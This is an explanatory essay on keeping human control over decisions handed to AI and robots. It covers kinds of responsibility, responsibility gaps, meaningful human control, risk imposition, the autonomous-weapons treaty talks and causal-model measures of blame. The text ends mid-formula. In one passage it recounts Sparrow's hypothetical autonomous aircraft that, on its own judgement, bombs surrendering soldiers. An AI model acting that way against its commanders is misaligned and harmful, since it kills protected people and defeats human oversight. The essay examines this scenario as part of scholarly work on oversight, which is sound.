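# Keeping Human Control over Decisions Handed to Robots and AI: How Responsibility and Risk Are Represented

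## Handing decisions to machines: control, responsibility and risk

An outsourced decision is a choice that a person or organisation lets a machine make, wholly or largely, on their behalf. Public agencies use software to assess benefit claims, banks to approve credit, and hospitals to read scans. People remain answerable for the results, though they often cannot foresee or control what the machine does. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have tried to specify who is responsible for what, and how much risk a machine may take, in forms precise enough to use, such as equations, numerical measures, planning rules, design requirements and legal duties. These representations may be accurate without giving anyone more control over the machine.

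For example, a delivery drone arrives over a customer's garden and proposes a landing spot on the lawn. Its autopilot learned from earlier flights to judge landing sites and keeps adjusting as it flies. A remote overseer (the person who watches a machine and may approve, stop or change what it does) looks at the camera picture and either approves the landing or aborts it, which sends the drone back to the depot with the parcel. There is a 10% chance that the spot hides a hazard the camera cannot show, such as a child under a parasol. If the child is there and the drone lands, it injures the child. Otherwise, no harm follows.

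### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the overseer approves and the drone injures the child. "Who is responsible?" then has several correct answers, because "responsible" has several senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The overseer must inspect the picture and abort when in doubt, and the company must train her and keep the video link working. Porter and colleagues consider a role fair only if its duties are clear, suit the context, are feasible and do not clash with the holder's other duties. For example, they consider it unfeasible for a person to safely take back control of a self-driving vehicle in under ten seconds. An overseer who watches thirty drones and must also meet an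 hourly quota of landings probably has duties that are unfeasible and clash with each other.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action brought about an outcome, regardless of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The autopilot's proposal, the overseer's approval and the child's presence together suffice for the injury, but they would not without the approval, so the approval is a cause. By the same test, the proposal is also a cause, and perhaps so is an engineer's choice of a cheaper camera, but the test does not rank these causes.

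People are morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it, or if they must answer for it. Someone can have to answer for an outcome without being to blame. If approving the landing was the overseer's own act, others may ask her to explain it, but they may blame her only if she also failed in some duty.

Legal responsibility means liability to punishment or to pay compensation, and its rules differ from those of morality. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it and harm caused by that breach, while strict liability requires no fault. One person can be held liable for harm to which several contributed. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held liable. Uber settled with the family out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable.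 Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they treat the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears liability that others should share. The moral counterpart is Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

Under this scheme, the autopilot can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have moral or legal duties. Most writers on the subject agree.

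All four senses of responsibility have a direction in time. Backward-looking responsibility is answering for what has happened, and forward-looking responsibility is having a duty to see that something does or does not happen. In the drone example, the lawn is clear nine times in ten. In those cases, an overseer who approves without looking at the picture has no injury to answer for, but she has failed in her forward-looking duty as badly as if a child had been under the parasol.

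### The conditions, and what a learning machine does to them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions for fairly blaming a person for an outcome. The person must be causally connected to the outcome (the causal condition), know what the action might lead to (the epistemic condition), and be free to act otherwise, with the right kind of control over the action (the control condition). Beckers formally defines the causal and epistemic conditions in *Moral responsibility for AI systems*, arguing that people are outsourcing more and more ethically weighty decisions to machines and need a definition that applies to them as well.

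Computing made the causal condition for responsibility hard to apply long before machines learned much. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and perhaps none would have been fatal alone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The drone raises the same problem, and the people involved include some whose only contribution was a garden that the autopilot learned from.

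Learning affects control more directly. Regulators who certify an aircraft type assume that the thousandth one built will behave like the first. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, point out that this assumption fails once each machine learns from its own surroundings. Two initially identical drones may respond differently to the same lawn after one has spent a year working over farmland and the other over crowded suburbs. Their designers decided what the drones were for, but did not choose this difference in behaviour. The company can reduce the problem by freezing the software before release, so that the drones fly with the version that passed the tests.

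Freezing does little to satisfy the epistemic condition. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so engineers find out what it has learned mainly by testing its behaviour. The overseer knows even less than the engineer, and may assume the machine has better information than it does. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not dispute the error, because they thought the cruiser's automated Aegis system gave its crew information that the other ships lacked.

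### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines create a new kind of case, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person can fairly be blamed. Normally, a maker transfers control of a device, and with it responsibility, to the user by specifying in the operating manual what the device will do. A user who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, is not to blame when it drops into a hole. Matthias worries that learning machines make such exceptions increasingly common.

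1. A person is justly responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in operation acts partly on what it picked up after leaving its maker, who can therefore neither predict nor prevent its particular errors.
3. The operator often cannot do so either, because no manual fixes what the machine will do, and because a person cannot supervise a machine that is much faster or better informed.
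4. So for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is justly responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, since simpler programs cannot do their work.
6. So morality and law must find some way to deal with the gap, other than blaming people for what they could not control.

The second premise is supported by how the machines learn. A lift system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and one day it may leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias argues that even if its maker can prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, this statistical fact does not rule out individual failures, and so does not settle who is responsible for them.

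That reply is doubtful, because the drone company knows about the 10% and sends the drone out anyway. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, observes that a person who chooses to use a dangerous device driven by a randomising algorithm can sensibly be held responsible for the harm it does, even though nobody could have predicted or controlled that harm. So unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. Whether there is a gap depends largely on whether the first premise requires control over the particular landing or only over the decision to fly. Matthias himself allows in a note that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of their dangers.

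Sparrow's version in *Killer Robots* (2007) requires a stronger kind of machine. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered.

1. A war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it; anything less treats the enemy like vermin.
2. The programmers cannot be, since they built a system to make choices other than those they foresaw. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
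3. The commanding officer cannot be, since orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. The machine cannot be, since responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that machines lack.
5. No other candidate remains.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Matthias assumes the machines will be used and wants new rules, whereas Sparrow wants them kept out of war. Sparrow compares them with child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control and too little to be held responsible themselves. But he grants that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for stray shells. The drone's autopilot is also closer to artillery. It selects a patch of grass in pursuit of someone else's goal, and Nyholm would describe it as a junior partner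 under human supervision, which makes responsibility gaps much less likely. Some philosophers go further and deny that such gaps exist at all.

### In, on and out of the loop

The obvious remedy is to keep a person involved in the decision. With a human *in* the loop, the drone hovers until the overseer approves the landing. With a human *on* the loop, it lands after, say, eight seconds unless she aborts. With the human *out* of the loop, it lands unaided, and people can influence it only beforehand, by deciding where it may fly, or afterwards. If the landing injures someone, the overseer approved it in the first case, did not stop it in the second, and played no part in the third.

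Sparrow expects the first arrangement to be unstable in war. Combat is becoming too fast for human approval, the enemy can jam the link, and an army that dispenses with approval gains an advantage over one that keeps it. Businesses face a milder version of the same pressure because an overseer's time costs money. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, which nobody would need if an expert were on hand to check every diagnosis. Even when a human must approve each decision, a computer can influence it. Sparrow's fighter pilot decides whether to fire, but acts on icons that a computer has already marked as friend or foe. The drone overseer is in much the same position if her screen tints the lawn green for "safe".

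*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, catalogues how oversight turns into a formality. It treats a decision as automated in effect if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a program that scored the risk of reoffending. They had the final say on custody but frequently followed the score. In other cases the humans lack authority. In 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of British students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

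Operators may also hesitate to intervene for fear that the machine is right, and in the drone example this fear is reasonable. If an overseer aborts every landing with a 10% chance of a hazard, nine in ten of those landings would have been safe. Her manager sees the returned parcels but not the accidents she prevented. This has led to proposals for stricter standards than giving a person an abort button. One is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who understands it.

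A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter methods where it is low. Applying that advice requires a way to express how large a risk is and who faces it.

### Risk and the people who bear it

In technical work, risk usually means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. Let *h* be the badness of the injury and *b* the value of a completed delivery, and ignore the hazards of the flight home. The expected harm of landing is 0.1 × *h*, so a rule that maximises expected value favours landing when *b* is greater than 0.1 × *h*, which means the injury is less than ten times as bad as the delivery is good. Almost nobody would think this true of injuring a child and delivering a parcel, so on these figures the overseer should abort.

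The 10% can mean two things, as Placani and Broadhead explain in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*. It may be a frequency, meaning that a tenth of all the spots that looked like this one hid a hazard. Somebody then has to choose the comparison class, and the figure for lawns in general may differ from the figure for lawns on summer afternoons. Or it may be a degree of belief, in which case an overseer who notices toys on the grass has good reason to put it higher than the autopilot does.

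Multiplying probability by severity also leaves out much that matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule requires the first option, even if it seems unfair to put one person in so much danger. Judging decisions by their actual results is no better, since an overseer who gave approval without checking would have decided rightly if the lawn happened to be empty.

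Above all, the arithmetic leaves out the fact that one party often imposes a risk on another. Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that each person has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed in this way, which holds unless something overrides it. Something must override it quite often, since otherwise nobody could drive through a town. Reciprocity may be part of the justification, because drivers endanger one another and all of them gain. But drone delivery can also endanger people who gain little from it, such as a neighbour's child who never orders anything by drone.

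Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply a model that sorts the people involved by who decides, who benefits and who is exposed to the risk. Other criteria include whether the exposed share in the benefits, whether they know of the risk and have a say in it, and whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure. One person can hold several of these positions. With the drone, the company decides to offer the service and profits from it, the customer benefits and is somewhat exposed, and the child is exposed without being asked. The overseer makes the last decision and gains little from it beyond her wages. The drone cannot hurt her, but she risks taking the blame, which is not counted when risk is calculated as probability times injury.

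### What a representation of responsibility is for

A representation of responsibility states explicitly who answers for what, or to what degree, in a form that a person or program can apply. People want these representations for different purposes, and a representation that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

One purpose is to judge a case afterwards. Investigators could put the accident into a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. Here the drone lands if the autopilot proposes landing and the overseer approves, and the child is injured if the drone lands and the hazard is present. The investigators can then set the approval to "no" and work out what would have happened. This may help them assign blame more fairly, and the company may learn something for its next drone, but the analysis comes too late to prevent this accident.

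Another approach is to guide the machine's own choice. The company could program the autopilot never to propose a landing whose expected harm exceeds some limit. This would make the garden safer and might well prevent the injury, but it also removes options before the overseer sees them. She therefore decides less, and any control people gain belongs to those who set the limit.

The remaining purpose is to tell people in advance what they must answer for. A written allocation might make the overseer answerable for checking the picture, and the company for keeping the 10% estimate accurate and giving her enough time to look. If she has the time, information and authority to carry out her duty, she may be able to direct what happens over the lawn. Otherwise, the document mainly settles in advance who will be blamed. Which of these uses, if any, gives a person more control over the machine?

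## Meaningful human control: systems that answer to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can control a machine, in the sense that matters for responsibility, without operating it. A town council that bans drone landings near playgrounds, for example, keeps all drones away from the children there without operating any. By contrast, an overseer who presses "approve" whenever her screen turns green uses the controls but has little influence over where the drone lands.

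Ordinary judgements about blame support the view that people can be responsible for an outcome because of control they had earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin gives up all influence over the result, but she still has to answer for it because she knew she was relying on chance.

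Hands-on control can also make things worse. When two aircraft come dangerously close, pilots by default defer to an automatic collision avoidance system, because the manoeuvre has to happen in a split second. Requiring a human to decide would probably cause collisions. Pilots can stay in control by checking beforehand, or having others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and by learning when to override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding their own system. The same reasoning favours a drone that breaks off a landing by itself when a child runs onto the lawn, because no remote overseer would react in time.

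### Guidance control, extended to machines

The theory adapts an account of ordinary human action that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They are compatibilists: they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions are caused, like any other event. On this view, handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove human responsibility. Responsibility depends on the process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. A person has *guidance control* over an action if the mechanism meets two conditions.

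The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that she ought to go out and help a person lying in the street but still be unable to leave the house, in which case her mechanism is not responsive enough.

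The mechanism must also be the person's own, and she makes it so by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see, from evidence, that her decisions have effects and that others may react morally to her because of them. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons but doesn't meet this condition, because the reasons are someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the mechanism beyond the person. Some philosophers of mind hold that human decisions take place partly in tools and surroundings, and on that view a machine can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts. The mechanism behind a drone landing would include the autopilot, the camera, the overseer and the company's rules. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the *tracking* condition, and ownership the *tracing* condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard both as necessary for meaningful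 human control.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it is demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer win match point in the Wimbledon final and switches off. Unknown to her, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes and he wins again. Her belief that he is the champion is true and justified, but she does not know it, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick therefore requires a belief to vary with the facts. Let *C* mean that a child is on the lawn. The drone system tracks this fact if two conditionals hold:

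- if *C* were false, the system would not register a child;
- if *C* were true, the system would register a child.

Both conditionals describe what would happen in other circumstances, so a good track record does not establish them. Probabilistic machines can still qualify if they are reliable enough for the purpose, and someone has to decide how reliable is enough.

The system must track both the facts and the reasons people have for acting on them. If the people whose reasons count came to think that landing next to a dog was unacceptable too, the drone's behaviour would have to change, perhaps after a software update.

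A drone can land safely for months and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. A drone's autopilot could make a similar mistake if it were trained in gardens where children always had bright plastic toys around them. It would treat a lawn without toys as empty and usually be right, but it would not react to a child reading under a parasol. The company's chief engineer might know this and openly accept responsibility for the flights until new software arrives. The system would then meet the tracing condition, because she understands the machine and her responsibility for it, but it would still fail the tracking condition, because the landings depend on plastic toys when they should depend on children.

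The drone in the running example has a related problem. Its camera cannot show the hidden child, so the autopilot and the overseer would do the same thing whether or not the child was there. The system therefore does not track the child, however carefully the overseer studies the picture. But it can track the risk. An overseer who knows about the 10% risk and aborts is responding to the reason against exposing a child to that chance of injury. The company could also change the garden and deliver only to fenced landing pads. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

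### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for what the system does.

At least one person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A drone service can have the same fault. Suppose the drone has a heat-sensing camera that finds children under parasols but cannot tell skin from paving above 35 degrees. The engineers know this and assume that the overseer will stop landings on such days.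 The overseer knows that she must answer for the landings but believes that the camera works in any weather. In a town where such heat is rare, the drone responds to children reliably and tracking is arguably good enough, but nobody meets the tracing condition. If the drone injures a child on a hot day, the engineers and the overseer can blame each other with some justification.

Tracing is therefore meant to prevent harm as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards. Users have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. One page on the camera's temperature limits would have allowed the overseer to make that check.

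### Four properties to design for

These conditions are still too general for an engineer to build to. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derive four more concrete properties from them in *Meaningful human control*. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, developed the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and software that scores job interviews. They did not test the properties in an experiment.

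Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues begin with an explicit domain of morally loaded situations, which they call the moral operational design domain. Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can drive itself. The researchers also ask where it ought to. The drone may be able to land on any flat surface in light wind, but its moral domain excludes school fields at break time and gardens whose owners have not agreed. The company can enforce such boundaries by geofencing, which keeps a drone out of marked areas. Many moral limits are harder to encode because people disagree about them and they are hard to measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people to decide when a system should depart from its limits, and whether to use it in a given setting at all.

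The next property is that the humans and the machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context. A representation is close to what psychologists call a mental model, which lets someone describe, explain and predict how a system behaves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want it to cover the tasks and who performs them, the desired outcomes, the environment, what each party can and cannot do, and the human reasons that belong to the moral domain. Because reasons change over time and between places, both the humans and the machine must be able to update their representations.

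Mistakes about roles are especially dangerous. If the driver believes the car is in control and the car's software has assigned control to the driver, nobody is driving. The drone's overseer might think it will hover until she answers, when it is set to land after eight seconds.

Each side also needs to allow for the other's limits. The overseer must know that the camera cannot see under a parasol, or she will rely on it too much. The autopilot needs an estimate of how long she takes to judge a picture and how many other drones she is watching, so that it can send its proposal early enough. The two representations need not be identical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high, which works for a crew who know about the error but misleads a new crew who haven't been told.

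Designers must also decide how much detail to include. An automated car might represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also their height, age and intentions. An autopilot that represents a toddler as a moving obstacle of a certain size can avoid hitting the child, but it cannot keep a greater distance from toddlers than from adult gardeners if its data doesn't distinguish them. What the machine represents therefore limits which reasons it can track. Some of the concepts represented are also disputed. In automated hiring, the applicant and the employer may understand "teamwork" differently, and the software may use a third definition.

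People can acquire their representations through training, explanations and well-designed displays, or from the machine's behaviour. For example, a drone could descend a few metres towards its chosen spot and pause to show the overseer what it is about to do. Software can also try to infer people's values from their behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this is enough on its own, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality the method assumes. An autopilot that learned from the approvals of hurried overseers might infer that they care little about children.

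For responsibility, they adopt an ordering from earlier work on human–machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The overseer has authority to abort every landing. If three drones propose landings at the same moment and each waits eight seconds, she has less than three seconds per picture. She then has more authority than ability, so it would be unfair to hold her fully responsible for a missed hazard. The company can correct this by giving her fewer drones or more time. Her ability can also decline without a change in the rules, since people who only supervise lose skill and awareness of the situation.

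The remaining property is an explicit link between the machine's actions and people's decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system must know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if the machine carries it out. An investigator must also be able to readily identify the human decisions behind any outcome, which requires the company to log them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They suggest that information-theoretic measures of a person's causal contribution could help establish these links, once researchers relax some simplifying assumptions.

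They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. They leave open how much of each is enough.

### Attempts to put the idea to work

Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, develops the idea through interviews, then software, then tests with drivers. Suryana first asked experts on automated vehicles which human reasons should influence manoeuvres in everyday but ethically unclear traffic, such as overtaking a cyclist. The experts put safety first and were flexible about following traffic rules. They usually gave several reasons at once. These reasons ranged from broad norms to details of steering and depended on the situation, so a fixed list of values with fixed weights would not capture them.

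The dissertation then turns reasons into a form that software can use. A supervisory layer runs alongside the car's existing planner, which generates possible trajectories. The layer scores each trajectory against the reasons of each person involved, combines the scores, accounts for the balance between people and selects a trajectory. Manufacturers would not need to design new controllers.

In a dissertation, Suryana studied whether meaningful human control is observable in practice. Users of partially automated cars, including Teslas, gave accounts in which tracking and tracing were reflected in their sense of safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene. Driving-simulator data on car and driver behaviour captured some aspects of tracking in particular encounters but could not show whether tracing held. A proposition accompanying the dissertation states that operators will keep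 feeling responsible only while they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a machine that seldom seems dangerous will weaken its operator's sense of responsibility, which is part of what tracing requires.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) covers safety-critical systems in general, drawing on defence, driving and healthcare. The framework starts from the machine and its user and maps everyone who can influence them. The user and any remote supervisor are *proximal*, or close to the machine, while designers, trainers, regulators and society at large are *distal*, or further away. Control can improve at both distances, as when an overseer learns from experience, a manufacturer issues an update or a regulator changes a rule. Calvert also recommends redundancy, a backup for when the main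 arrangement fails, which the original theory did not include. For the drone company, such a map would at least show that nobody is in charge of telling overseers about the heat-sensing camera. It does not specify which reasons the drone should respond to, and Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture in the framework than tracing.

A more modest proposal addresses the overseer's ignorance by giving her *defeaters*, reasons that count against the machine's output in a particular case. She usually cannot verify the autopilot's output, so she depends on it for her knowledge. When it is wrong, she makes a bad decision and acts on something she does not know. An undercutting defeater is information that the system is unreliable here, such as a wet lens or a garden unlike any in the training data. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is false, such as a message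 from the customer that the children are outside. Designers would list the ways the system can go wrong and build a signal for each. The case study for this approach was the Dutch tax agency's risk classification algorithm.

Suppose the garden has a motion sensor that goes off in 80% of cases when a child is hidden there and in 10% of cases when none is. If it goes off, the probability of a hidden child rises from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If it stays silent, the probability falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%. The overseer would otherwise have to treat all these lawns alike, but the sensor lets her decisions vary with the presence of the child, which is what tracking requires. Whether 2.4% is low enough to land is still a moral question, and the sensor does nothing about errors that the designers failed to list.

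### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but whose reasons it should track depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. A drone could therefore be under meaningful human control while not responding to its overseer's wishes, provided it tracked the relevant reasons of the aviation regulator. They also imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. In their view, this weapon satisfies both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. This is sensible as an account of responsibility, since the commander is plainly to blame, but it fits badly with a definition built on the *relevant* moral reasons. If the deployer's aims determine which reasons are relevant, a company indifferent to its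 customers' neighbours could have a drone that endangers the neighbours' children and is still under meaningful human control.

Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that designers who formalise reasons have to assume which ones are relevant. Designers' knowledge of this is limited, so the resulting system is likely to miss what people care about.

Even a complete list of people and reasons would leave a choice to make. Suppose a program scores three options for the drone from 0 to 1 by how well each serves the three parties' reasons (the numbers are invented).

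| Option | Customer | Company | Neighbour's child | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the lawn | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Lower the parcel at the gate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Return to the depot | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The drone lands on the lawn if it follows a rule that picks the highest average, but takes the parcel to the gate if the rule protects whoever comes off worst. Both rules respond to everyone's reasons, and the person who chooses between them decides how much risk the child bears.

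Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of this. They hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, and that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about which norms apply. They expect public authority to settle part of this disagreement. An automated car, for example, should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would involve the affected people in the specification from the start. These replies keep the theory consistent, but they mean that it cannot by itself protect the neighbour's child, because her protection depends on who takes part when the company or the regulator writes down the reasons.

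### Measuring tracking and tracing

The company could try to test tracking by placing a child-sized dummy in 100 gardens, leaving another 100 empty, and counting how often the autopilot proposes a landing. If it proposes landing in 90 gardens of each kind, it is not responding to the dummy. If it never proposes a landing, it is safe but does not respond to the reasons for delivering. If it proposes 5 landings with the dummy and 90 without, it responds reasonably well to the reasons for both safety and delivery.

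Such a test covers only the reasons and circumstances that the testers thought of. If they put toys beside every dummy, the toy-detecting autopilot passes. They can vary the gardens more widely. Suryana's simulator results suggest that such measurement is feasible for particular encounters, but it does not assess the system as a whole. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control.

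Tracing concerns what people understand, so it needs other evidence. Calvert describes a "cascade" model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. An auditor could assess the drone company in a similar way by interviewing staff and checking their training and authority, since flight data alone would reveal little.

A company could try to satisfy the tracing condition with little effort, because the condition requires just one person, who need only be "in the position to understand" the system. The company might send the overseer on a half-day course, have her sign a statement and declare the condition met. The definition also does not require the system to track that person's reasons. The drone could respond to the company's wish for quick deliveries while the overseer answers for the injuries, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

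Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject the half-day course. They doubt that military commanders meet the condition just because official procedures require them to assess their weapons. A general would have to weigh the weapon's accuracy, its vulnerability to hacking, its ability to comply with the law in that setting, the chances of switching it off in time, the presence of civilians and the training of the operators. They conclude that tracing requires people who are really able and motivated to prevent harm. The requirement that responsibility never exceed authority or ability also rules out making the overseer a scapegoat. The logs behind the backward link help her less, because they make it easier to find out who approved a landing but give that person no more influence over it. Experiments can test how far people adjust their blame to tracking and tracing.

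### From the weapons debate to Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argued that robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide over life and death, and that such weapons would create responsibility gaps. In response to these concerns, the advocacy group Article 36 and others proposed the principle that humans must stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain responsible for them. The principle won wide support, partly because it did not define such control.

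Some writers insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with neither view. They argue that a weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control with nobody present at the attack, but they judged that the robots of 2018 would not be under such control if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. Calvert reports a more practical scheme by Amoroso and Tamburrini, in which rules set the required form of control according to the weapon's mission, location and manner of operation. People might have to confine the weapon to a set area, supervise it throughout, or make every critical decision themselves.

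States have discussed binding rules on AI weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In October 2026 the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed a mandate for the convention's review conference, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, which Løvold saw as a sign of broad support for international controls.

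The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the 128 parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the result as a minimal consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome and renewed its call for legally binding rules.

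## Computing responsibility from causal models

Investigators can use the tracing condition to get from an accident back to the people behind it, but not to measure how much each person contributed. Some computer scientists and philosophers believe a program could calculate this. They define responsibility by comparing what happened with what would have happened, or would probably have happened, if someone had acted differently. Their best argument is that intuitions about blame become unreliable when many people and machines contribute to an outcome. With an exact definition, investigators have to state their assumptions, and those who share assumptions will get the same answer. Beckers also wants a definition that a machine can apply to its own options before it acts.

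### Variables, equations and interventions

The method builds on the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the drone example, five variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *P*: the autopilot proposes the landing;
- *A*: the overseer approves it;
- *C*: there is a child at the spot, out of the camera's view;
- *L*: the drone lands;
- *I*: the landing injures the child.

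Two structural equations connect them, with ∧ standing for "and":

*L* = *P* ∧ *A*

*I* = *L* ∧ *C*

Factors outside the model determine *P*, *A* and *C*, and a particular setting of those factors is called a context. In the accident, all three variables are 1, so *L* and *I* are also 1.

An intervention replaces the value of one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting *A* to 0 changes *L* to 0 and then *I* to 0, but it does not change *C*, because aborting a landing does not remove a child from the lawn. Flight records cannot replace this step. If overseers abort mostly when they see toys on the grass, the records will show more children in gardens where overseers aborted, even though aborting protects children.

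The obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have occurred without it, fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw. Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation handles this case by letting the investigator hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that Billy did not throw. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw counts as a cause.

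### Counting the changes

In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this yes-or-no definition into a number. The degree of responsibility of an action for an outcome is

1/(*k* + 1)

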